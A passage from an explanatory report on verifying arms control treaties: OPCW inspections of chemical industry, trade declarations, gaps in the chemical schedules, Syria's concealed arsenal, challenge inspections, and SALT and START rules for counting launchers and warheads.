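| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

The 2025 figures come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At that year's rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 site about once every five years and one of the other facilities about once every 34 years. Each of the latter has roughly a one in four chance of a visit within ten years. That may be enough to persuade a manager who is careless about paperwork to improve, but a government planning a secret weapons programme could accept the risk or use an undeclared site.

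The number of inspections has also fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the director-general warned that security problems and travel costs might prevent it from completing that year's inspections.

States have long disagreed about where inspectors should go. Western governments have pressed for more visits to other facilities, because a versatile plant could switch to weapons production more easily than a large plant built for one product. China, India and other developing countries have argued that inspections should follow the schedules, starting with the most dangerous chemicals. The Western argument is sound for versatile plants, but the declarations make them hard to identify. A company has to report such a site's address, its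 main activities and roughly how many plants it contains, but does not have to name the chemicals. More detailed declarations would probably improve the selection of sites more than a few dozen extra random visits would.

Inspectors mostly find faulty paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that a team could not settle. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Declaration errors led to three inspections of sites that were not inspectable. These results are reassuring about declared industry but, like those of the IAEA's routine inspections, provide little information about undeclared sites.

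### Reports from companies and governments

Every state with relevant industry has to report the past year's activities by 31 March. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 states met the deadline for 2025, including six that had nothing to declare. For 2024, 76 states met the deadline and another 25 reported during the following twelve months. Kuwait's declaration for 2024, which included a Schedule 2 site, arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Until a declaration arrives, the OPCW has to plan its inspections from older information.

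Governments submit national totals as well as declarations for individual sites. For each Schedule 2 chemical, these totals cover the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by country. The OPCW does not combine the figures into a worldwide balance like the one the IAEA keeps for uranium in peaceful use, for reasons of both chemistry and scale.

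Chemical processing does not destroy uranium atoms, so the IAEA can follow them from one compound to the next. Phosgene ceases to exist when a factory turns it into plastic. To balance a country's phosgene, inspectors would need to know how much every factory had converted and how efficiently:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − consumption

States report production, imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals but not consumption, so a full material balance cannot be calculated. Reporting thresholds exclude small producers, and mixtures that contain little of a listed chemical are mostly exempt. Every nuclear weapon must contain uranium or plutonium, but chemical weapons have no scarce element in common, and a state could make them from unlisted ingredients that do not appear in the accounts.

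Even complete figures would not be precise enough. According to the OPCW, international trade in Schedule 3 chemicals was about 569,000 tonnes in 2023. A 1% error in that figure would be about 5,700 tonnes, more than four times the stockpile that Syria declared when it joined the convention.

The convention comes closest to material accountancy in its rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. The operator of a small-scale plant reports how much of each chemical it made, received, consumed and shipped during the year, the most it held at any time, and how much remained at the end. Because there are only 28 declared facilities worldwide and each state is limited to one tonne, inspectors can compare these figures with the stock in detail.

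### When exporters and importers disagree

International trade gives the OPCW one independent check on governments' reports, because the exporter and the importer both report each shipment. The check works very well for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had done so for the other.

The results for the other schedules were much worse. The OPCW counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between parties, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two sides' figures differed in 567 of those 807 cases, or 70%, and 89 states were involved.

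Most of these mismatches probably have innocent causes. If 500 tonnes leave one port in December and reach another in January, the exporter counts them in one year and the importer in the next, and both reports are correct. A trader may send goods through a third country, so that the importer names the wrong source. Customs codes often group a listed chemical with unlisted ones, and governments apply different rules to mixtures. Some importing countries have no law requiring companies to report. The OPCW held a workshop in Madrid in October 2024 on resolving these mismatches (OPCW, 2025).

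Trade figures are a poor way to catch a diversion because they produce so many false alarms. When 567 entries disagree, analysts cannot tell from the numbers alone which one, if any, involves a chemical headed for a weapons programme. A reprocessing plant with a large measurement error presents a similar problem, but much of the error in trade figures is administrative, and governments could reduce it by agreeing on common reporting rules.

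### How the lists age

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the bottle used to carry the poison. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents before the convention existed, but none was then on its schedules. The attack still broke the convention, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. But the omission did affect routine verification, because a laboratory that made a Novichok agent did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

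In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The proposals added four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichok agents and one for an unrelated group of toxic carbamates. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Governments had hesitated partly because a new entry has to state which chemicals it covers, so listing a little-known agent draws attention to it.

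The revised list was soon out of date. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not covered by either. Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any schedule either, although the OPCW's director-general describes it as more toxic than VX. According to the OPCW statement, he replied to the five governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin.

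States dealt with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful anaesthetics, by clarifying the ban instead of extending a list. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could argue that this was law enforcement, which the convention permits. In December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using these chemicals as aerosols is not consistent with law enforcement. Hospitals can keep using them without new declarations. But the decision gives inspectors no declared quantities to check, and a government that rejects it can stockpile the drugs as medical supplies.

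The convention defines production as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction", and the rules for other facilities refer to production by synthesis. Companies now make many chemicals with enzymes or living cells, and states have not settled whether all such plants must be declared. The OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended declaring them all, since what matters is the product. States discussed these *bio-mediated processes* again in 2024, together with highly active pharmaceutical ingredients. These ingredients can be potent in tiny doses, so a factory may make a dangerous amount while staying far below a threshold of 30 or 200 tonnes.

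Longer lists would only partly solve these problems. Companies can comply with a list easily by looking up their products, and customs officers can be trained to recognise the names. But each addition means more declarations for the inspectorate and more work for companies, and chemists can alter a molecule faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Artificial intelligence tools that predict the properties of molecules, which the OPCW's advisers have studied, may make unlisted poisons easier to find. The general purpose criterion already covers such poisons, but it is usually applied only after someone finds evidence of a weapons programme or an attack.

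### Trade secrets and managed access

Chemical companies have good reason to be wary of inspectors. A flow diagram, a catalyst or the temperature in a vessel can be the result of years of research, and competitors can learn about a company's costs and customers from its production figures. The convention depended on the industry's cooperation, and companies took part in trial inspections while governments were still negotiating. It requires the OPCW to work in the least intrusive way possible, request only the information it needs, and avoid hampering economic or technological development. A separate annex sets out how staff must protect confidential information. States can also reject an individual inspector, but only before the OPCW announces an inspection by that person.

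If inspectors ask to see parts of a site beyond the declared plant, the rules of *managed access* generally apply. The operator may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of touring them all. If the operator withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to chemical weapons. Managed access suits the task well because inspectors can check that a company is not making sarin without learning how it makes a dye.

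The operator may also insist that inspectors test samples only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. Inspectors can do this with software that compares a sample with a library of known substances and hides anything that doesn't match. This keeps the company's recipe secret and would still reveal a listed nerve agent, but it would also hide an unlisted one.

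## Chemical weapons stockpiles and production facilities

Inspectors at a factory that makes phosgene have to judge whether the amounts fit a lawful purpose. They don't have to make that judgement about a declared nerve-agent shell or the plant that filled it, because the owner has already admitted that the shell is a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the owner to destroy every such shell.

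Elimination also makes accounting simpler. A declared stockpile receives no deliveries, so inspectors can count it, seal it and track it until it has all been destroyed. A reprocessing plant takes in new plutonium every year, which introduces new measurement errors every year.

### Counting weapons until they are gone

A state must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the rules published by the OPCW, it must give the total weight of each chemical, the coordinates of every store, and the type, calibre and number of munitions in each store, along with the amount of agent each munition holds. It must also declare empty shells designed for chemicals. For a binary weapon, in which two ingredients combine to form the agent only when the weapon is used, the state declares the most agent the main ingredient could yield, assuming a perfect reaction.

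From then on, weapons may leave the store only for destruction. Inspectors check the inventory, seal the store and can tag individual shells for later sampling. They choose what to examine and have unimpeded access, because a weapons store contains no trade secrets.

Inspectors verify chemical weapons stockpiles mostly by counting items, as they do with fuel assemblies in a reactor. If a state declares 10,000 mustard shells at a storage site and 9,990 reach the destruction plant, inspectors can tell that ten are missing without weighing the liquid inside.

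A state may choose how to destroy its chemical weapons, but it may not dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. It must give inspectors at least four hours' notice before each shipment leaves the storage site. Inspectors stay at the destruction plant while it operates. They check what goes in and what comes out, and confirm that workers have cut up or crushed the metal casings so that nobody can refill them. Destruction must be essentially irreversible. By contrast, Iran's surplus centrifuges went into storage under the 2015 nuclear deal and remained usable.

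The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states ten years to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons, with extensions to 15 years at most. For the original members, the final deadline was April 2012. Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until 2023, largely because safe destruction was harder and more expensive than the negotiators had expected. Throughout the delay, inspectors knew how many weapons remained and where they were.

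### Every production plant since 1946

States must also declare every facility that has made or filled chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, including those already demolished. The Verification Annex reprinted by FAS requires each declaration to give the facility's owners, its exact location, the agents made, the dates of production and the yearly capacity. States must also report past transfers of production equipment.

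A plant's production history helps inspectors test the stockpile declaration. If a plant could make 100 tonnes a year and ran for five years, it made at most 500 tonnes. A state that declares only 200 tonnes from that plant has to explain whether the plant ran below capacity or what happened to the rest.

The state then closes the plant. It disconnects the production equipment, bolts solid plates into the pipes and cuts the road and rail links for heavy transport. Inspectors arrive between 90 and 120 days after the treaty takes effect for the state. They check the inventory of buildings and equipment and install seals and other devices that would reveal if anyone restarted the plant or removed equipment. They may return up to four times a year until the state has destroyed every item on the list.

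### Specialised and standard equipment

A state can ask to convert a plant to peaceful production. Which equipment it may keep depends on whether the equipment is specialised or standard.

*Specialised equipment* includes the main production line for the agent, any other equipment that has touched the agent or would touch it in operation, and machines that fill munitions. It also includes items built for a weapons plant with features that ordinary industry does not need, such as extra containment or corrosion-resistant vessels of high-nickel alloy. *Standard equipment* is what chemical companies generally use, as well as items such as fire engines and telephones.

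The definition of specialised equipment depends on an item's history as well as its design. An ordinary steel vessel becomes specialised once it has held sarin, even if pesticide makers buy the same model. The rule is less useful at an undeclared plant, where the vessel would look ordinary to an inspector who did not know its history.

If a state demolishes a chemical weapons production plant, it must destroy the buildings and all the equipment, specialised and standard. If it converts the plant instead, it must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary industrial ones. The Conference of the States Parties must approve the conversion. The converted plant may never handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and it may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the OPCW's Executive Council finds that this poses no risk.

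Conversion preserves a useful factory but leaves the site and some of its equipment in place. For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors can therefore enter at any time, see everything and take samples from any area. The Council then decides what further checks are needed.

According to an OPCW background paper for a 2019 United Nations conference, 14 states had declared 97 production facilities by the end of 2018, and had destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23. NACWC reports that seven of the converted plants are still being monitored.

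### The end of the declared stockpiles

NACWC's *Demilitarisation* records that workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the American stockpile, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The American stockpile was the last declared stockpile in the world to be destroyed. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Eight states had declared these weapons, and about 70,500 tonnes were in the most dangerous category, those based on Schedule 1 chemicals.

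The total does not cover the four states outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It also leaves out old munitions that people still dig up on former battlefields. In Iraq, the contents of two wrecked bunkers were too dangerous to inventory, so the government sealed both in concrete, and the OPCW verified the work in December 2017.

For any declared facility, inspectors have an address, a list of items and a clear test of when the work is finished. Once a state has said that its list of weapons plants is complete, any further plant is a breach simply because it exists. Inspectors would still have to find an undeclared machine for filling shells with sarin, but they would not then have to ask what its owner intended, as they would with a vat of thiodiglycol, which also has civilian uses.

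### Syria's changing declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention the following month and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Because of the civil war, an international operation shipped the chemicals out of the country in 2014. Crews neutralised the most dangerous ones aboard an American ship, the Cape Ray, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

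By then Syria's declaration was in doubt. In April 2014 the OPCW had set up a special team to examine its gaps, and that year Syria disclosed four more facilities. By mid-2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times, but no amendment showed that it was complete. The team found traces of nerve agent that the declared activities could not explain. Syria also said that it had converted some 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them, so inspectors had no bombs left to count. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

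The strongest evidence that Syria had kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It killed more than 80 people, 15 months after the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible.

Of the 18 incidents of likely or confirmed chemical weapons use in Syria that an OPCW fact-finding mission had identified by October 2019, 13 involved chlorine, three sarin and two mustard agent. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so Syria did not have to declare its civilian supplies, and removing 1,300 tonnes of other chemicals did not affect them. Because chlorine has large peaceful uses, the treaty does not count a chlorine plant as a weapons production facility, although it would count a workshop that turned cylinders into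 bombs. Investigators therefore had to reconstruct attacks using evidence from victims, witnesses and soil samples.

Inspections of suspected sites were little help. The Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections of Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) notes that Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it for security reasons and admitted the team on 25 February. Five weeks was ample time to move gas cylinders, and the team did not see every area. Later samples showed no scheduled chemicals, but this did not rule out chlorine, which is not a scheduled chemical. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, the United States and its allies fired 76 missiles at Barzah.

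### Discoveries after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW to look for what remained. Syria's envoy said that by June 2026 the authorities had assisted 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

In May 2026 an OPCW team found extensive records, related materials and undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. France told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden programme. Russia, which had protected Assad for years, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, but that objection does not explain away the rockets.

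Citing a "significant change in circumstances", the OPCW in July restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August, 42 undeclared aerial bombs were destroyed, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

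A lack of money may now delay the search. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and that the organization may have to pause destruction in Syria. The United States has also halted its own funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

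Libya followed a similar course. It declared its weapons in 2004, and the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 reported mustard shells that he had not declared. In both countries, inspectors learned of hidden weapons from new governments that had no reason to protect their predecessors. Inspectors cannot count on such help while the government that hid the weapons is still in power.

### Challenge inspections

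Any party to the convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site anywhere in another party's territory. Under Part X of the Verification Annex, reprinted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention website, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. If it objects to the boundary the requesting state has drawn around the site, it can propose another. The alternative must include the whole original area, although Greengarden expected Syria to offer a much narrower one. Under this rule, a state can keep inspectors further away during negotiations, but it can't exclude a suspicious building from the inspection.

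Inspectors must be given access to an undeclared site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. At a declared weapons facility the limit is about 27 hours, because the boundary is already settled. While they wait, inspectors can photograph traffic leaving the site and check lorries, but not private cars or people. In four and a half days, the inspected state could remove documents or a few cylinders, but it could not dismantle a production line and clean away every trace of nerve agent.

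Bertha (2021) notes in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years, and there is no sign that one has done so since. The Executive Council is not the main obstacle, because blocking a request takes 31 of its 41 votes. Greengarden counted 12 members likely to support an inspection of Syria in 2018, enough to prevent a block.

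Requesting a challenge inspection can be risky. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding thousands of tonnes of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection, perhaps for this reason. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. If the team finds nothing, a guilty government can claim that the OPCW has cleared it.

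Greengarden replies that several states could make the request together, that they could ask again after a clean result, and that thousands of public videos from Syria made secret evidence unnecessary. The first two points are reasonable. The third is weaker, because the videos show where the gas fell, while a request has to name the production or storage site.

Governments have also had less confrontational options than challenge inspections. In Syria, they created special investigation teams. More recently, *The Washington Post* reported that Sudan's authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons. Some parties responded by asking for clarification under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections, and the OPCW offered technical help, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

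It is hard to establish whether the unused power to request inspections still deters anyone, because nobody can observe the weapons programmes that governments decided against. Bertha argues that the power loses credibility with disuse, since the first request will attract enormous attention and raise expectations that the inspectors may not meet. A hypothetical example shows why disuse matters. If a government sees a 5% chance that anyone will request an inspection and a 60% chance that inspectors would then find its plant, its risk of exposure is 3%. Perfect inspectors would raise that risk only to 5%, whereas a 50% chance of a request would raise it to 30% with the same inspectors.

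Syria is strong evidence that the threat did not restrain a government with a powerful ally and little left to lose. It might still restrain a state that depends on foreign trade and has no such ally. But the parties did not use the power against Syria, even after repeated attacks and with its declaration openly in doubt, and this gives any government planning a secret plant good reason to expect that they will not use it.

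## Missile launchers in SALT and START I

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with SALT I only from a distance, so its limits had to apply to something satellites could photograph, and the negotiators chose the launcher. Over the next two decades, negotiators kept the launcher as the basic unit and added rules for estimating how many warheads each one represented, based on flight tests and outward appearance.

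### Why launchers were easier to count than missiles

A missile silo is a concrete shaft, often more than 20 metres deep, under a door that weighs many tonnes. It cannot be moved, and digging one takes many months, during which satellites can see the work. START I later counted a new silo once it had been dug and its concrete poured, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. Missile submarines are hard to find at sea, but each takes years to build in a shipyard, and satellites can photograph its launch-tube hatches in port.

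Troops can keep a missile in a shed or a railway wagon. A warhead would fit in a van, even inside its *re-entry vehicle*, the cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. A satellite image of a storage depot shows only a roof, so limits on missiles or warheads would have depended on figures that the other side could not check.

The number of launchers also mattered militarily because it capped how many missiles a side could fire in an opening attack, provided each launcher fired only once. SALT II therefore banned systems for reloading silos quickly and defined the normal requirement at a launch site as one missile per launcher, though a state could still keep spare missiles elsewhere.

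### SALT I: a freeze on silos and submarine tubes

The offensive half of SALT I was a five-year Interim Agreement. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as essentially a holding action, meant to limit competition while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. The Interim Agreement barred new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and let each side add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, only if it dismantled the same number of older launchers.

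| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union could scrap 210 old land-based launchers and put 210 new ones on submarines, keeping its total at 2,358. The agreement contained no figure for ICBM launchers. The figure of 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers was an American estimate, and the Soviet government did not have to confirm it because satellites would show any new silo, whatever the starting number. The United States accepted lower totals for itself partly because the freeze left out bombers, of which it had many more.

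The United States also had a lead in missiles with *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs), which it had begun to deploy in 1970. Such a missile carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one after another towards different targets. Under the freeze, replacing a single-warhead missile with a three-warhead one tripled the warheads in a silo without changing the launcher count, and both sides made such replacements for years. By September 1990 the United States had slightly fewer missile launchers than in 1972, but its missiles were counted as carrying 8,210 warheads, nearly five per launcher. Soviet missiles were counted as carrying 9,416, about four per launcher. Both warhead totals come from the official American commentary on START I in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

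Missiles also grew larger under SALT I. The agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what made a missile heavy. Atomic Archive notes that they could modernise launchers within specific dimensions. The Soviet Union soon installed the SS-19 in rebuilt SS-11 silos, which showed that silo size was a poor guide to the missile inside, since the SS-19 could carry about three times the payload of the SS-11.

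SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as any ICBM larger than the SS-19, so the SS-19, the largest missile in dispute, became the upper limit for light ICBMs. The treaty also barred states from enlarging a silo by more than 32% of its original volume. Because volume increases with the square of the diameter, a state could widen a silo by about 15% or deepen it by 32%, but not both.

### SALT II: counting launchers by type

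In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The limit on MIRVed systems created a new verification problem, because satellites could count silos but could not show what was under a missile's nose cone.

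Each side could follow the other's flight tests with radars, ships and aircraft, and see how many objects a missile released. The *type rules* in the SALT II treaty, printed in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), used these observations to classify launchers. If a country had ever tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, all missiles of that type counted as MIRVed. If a launcher had ever contained or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted as MIRVed, except those for tests and training.

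The type rules were designed to overcount MIRVed launchers. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with both single and multiple warheads, so a silo holding a single-warhead SS-18 still counted toward the MIRV ceiling. The overcounting disadvantaged the silo's owner, so the other side had little reason to worry about it. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for older missiles without MIRVs looked much like neighbouring SS-19 silos, so the two governments counted every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. For launchers built or substantially altered later, the treaty required visible external differences between those for MIRVed missiles and those for missiles without MIRVs.

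SALT II allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 from 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be MIRVed launchers or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within the 1,320, at most 1,200 could be missile launchers, and at most 820 could be launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. The treaty barred each side from putting more re-entry vehicles on an existing ICBM type than it had already tested on it, but did not cap the total number of warheads. The tested maximum was ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. A Soviet force of 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s would have filled the quota of 820 and could have carried 6,152 warheads. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs, with three warheads each, carried 1,650.

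The Minuteman III also showed that a test record could overstate what a country deployed. The United States had tested it with seven re-entry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three, and promised in an agreed statement not to test or deploy it with more than three. Soviet radars could monitor the tests but not the number of re-entry vehicles on missiles in silos. A country also could not evade the rule by rehearsing the release of extra warheads without dropping them, because each aiming and releasing manoeuvre in a test counted as a re-entry vehicle.

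### Observable differences on aircraft

Aircraft raised a similar difficulty, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had *functionally related observable differences*, features visible to satellites showing that it could not do a bomber's job. A missing bomb bay would be an example, since ground crews could not restore it quickly. The Soviet Union was to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

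An external difference was enough to show that an existing bomber did not carry long-range cruise missiles, even if the difference did not affect what the aircraft could do. The United States fitted its cruise-missile B-52Gs with rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage. Soviet analysts could identify these aircraft in photographs, but the lack of fairings did not prevent a crew from hanging cruise missiles under a B-52. The difference showed how the owner had classified the aircraft, and the parties to the treaty accepted the risk of a later change.

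The two sides never agreed on whether the Soviet Backfire bomber had enough range to count toward the ceilings. It stayed outside them, but Brezhnev confirmed that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year. President Carter called this commitment essential to the American obligations, in an exchange reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both observed it until 1986. When President Reagan abandoned it, he cited Soviet encryption and the SS-25, which the United States considered a second new type of ICBM where the treaty allowed only one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Under SALT II a missile was new if, for example, its length or payload differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. The Soviet Union called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13, but it encrypted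 data from its test flights, which made the payload harder for outsiders to calculate and so the claim harder to check.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The SS-25 travelled on a large lorry instead of sitting in a silo, so its launcher was about as mobile as the missile and could be hidden in a forest or a garage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 partly addressed the problem of mobile launchers by banning US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20.

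Workers at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer. Satellites could not detect that difference when a missile was inside a wagon.

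The treaty therefore let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, the day 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. At Votkinsk they could weigh and measure any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

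The imaging machine, an X-ray system called CargoScan, was not ready until early 1990, and the two sides then argued over starting the scans, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. Even so, the arrangement differed sharply from those of the SALT years. At a ceremony in June 1989, the head of the Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center said that two years earlier few people would have imagined foreign specialists watching products leave a missile factory, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

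The inspectors gave up seeing the work inside the plant in return for a reliable check on everything large that left it. They could not tell what the Soviet Union had made before they arrived or might be assembling at another plant. INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I to count permitted missiles instead of looking for a banned one.

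### START I: attributed warheads

START I, signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, and had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reach those limits. According to the American commentary, a "warhead" under START I was a unit of account, not a physical object. The parties agreed on a number of *attributed* warheads for each missile type, such as ten for the SS-18, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many.

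| | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | START I limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Of these, on heavy ICBMs | None | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| Combined missile payload (throw-weight), tonnes | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

A deployed launcher counted as containing a missile even if it was empty. Otherwise a state could have claimed that a silo was empty, and the other side could not have verified the claim by satellite. To avoid counting a missile twice, START I treated one removed for maintenance as still in its silo, provided that it stayed at the base and no other missile had replaced it.

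For a new missile type, the attributed number was the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any flight test. That left an obvious way to cheat, which was to test a large missile with two warheads and later deploy it with eight. START I countered this with a minimum based on payload:

minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

A missile that could lift 1,100 kilograms and was tested with 100-kilogram re-entry vehicles would count as carrying at least 4 warheads (40% of 1,100 is 440, and 440 ÷ 100 = 4.4). On modern missiles, re-entry vehicles take up about half the payload, and fuel and guidance equipment take up much of the rest. The Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient. The formula could therefore undercount the warheads on an efficient missile, but only by a limited amount.

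For missiles, the attributed number of warheads was mostly an upper limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), launcher counts showed how many warheads a side could deploy, but not necessarily how many it had deployed. Ten times a year, inspectors could also check that a chosen missile held no more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number. New START later made this method central to its counting.

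Each side could also remove warheads from existing missile types and claim a lower attributed number, up to a total reduction of 1,250. For most types, a side that removed more than two warheads per missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a smaller one. The treaty did not define the platform or provide any way to verify its destruction. A side that kept the old platforms and the removed warheads could have reinstalled them, and the other side would have had to rely on occasional inspections to detect this.

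### The discount for bombers

The rules for bombers, by contrast, could undercount weapons. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each but could carry up to 16. The rules could thus leave out about 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons. Each bomber above those thresholds counted as the maximum number that any aircraft of the same type and variant was equipped to carry. Every B-52H above the threshold therefore counted as 20, although some could carry only 12 cruise missiles.

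Under START I, a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could hold. One reason for this discount was that air forces normally kept these weapons in storage, where satellites could not count them. The strategic argument was that a bomber needs hours to reach its target and has to get past air defences, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack. A letter released by the Reagan Library (2024) shows that Congressman Les Aspin had already pressed for reductions that recognised the difference between bombers and missiles. START I's counting rules reflected that difference, but as a result each side could lawfully have many more weapons than the headline limit of 6,000.

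### Shared data and open flight tests

SALT I included no declaration of ICBM launchers, but START I came with a long memorandum listing each side's missiles, launchers, bombers and facilities, with their technical characteristics. The parties updated it every six months and reported individual changes as they happened. Inspectors could make 15 visits a year to check the updated figures. The two governments published most of the data but kept geographic coordinates and site plans confidential.

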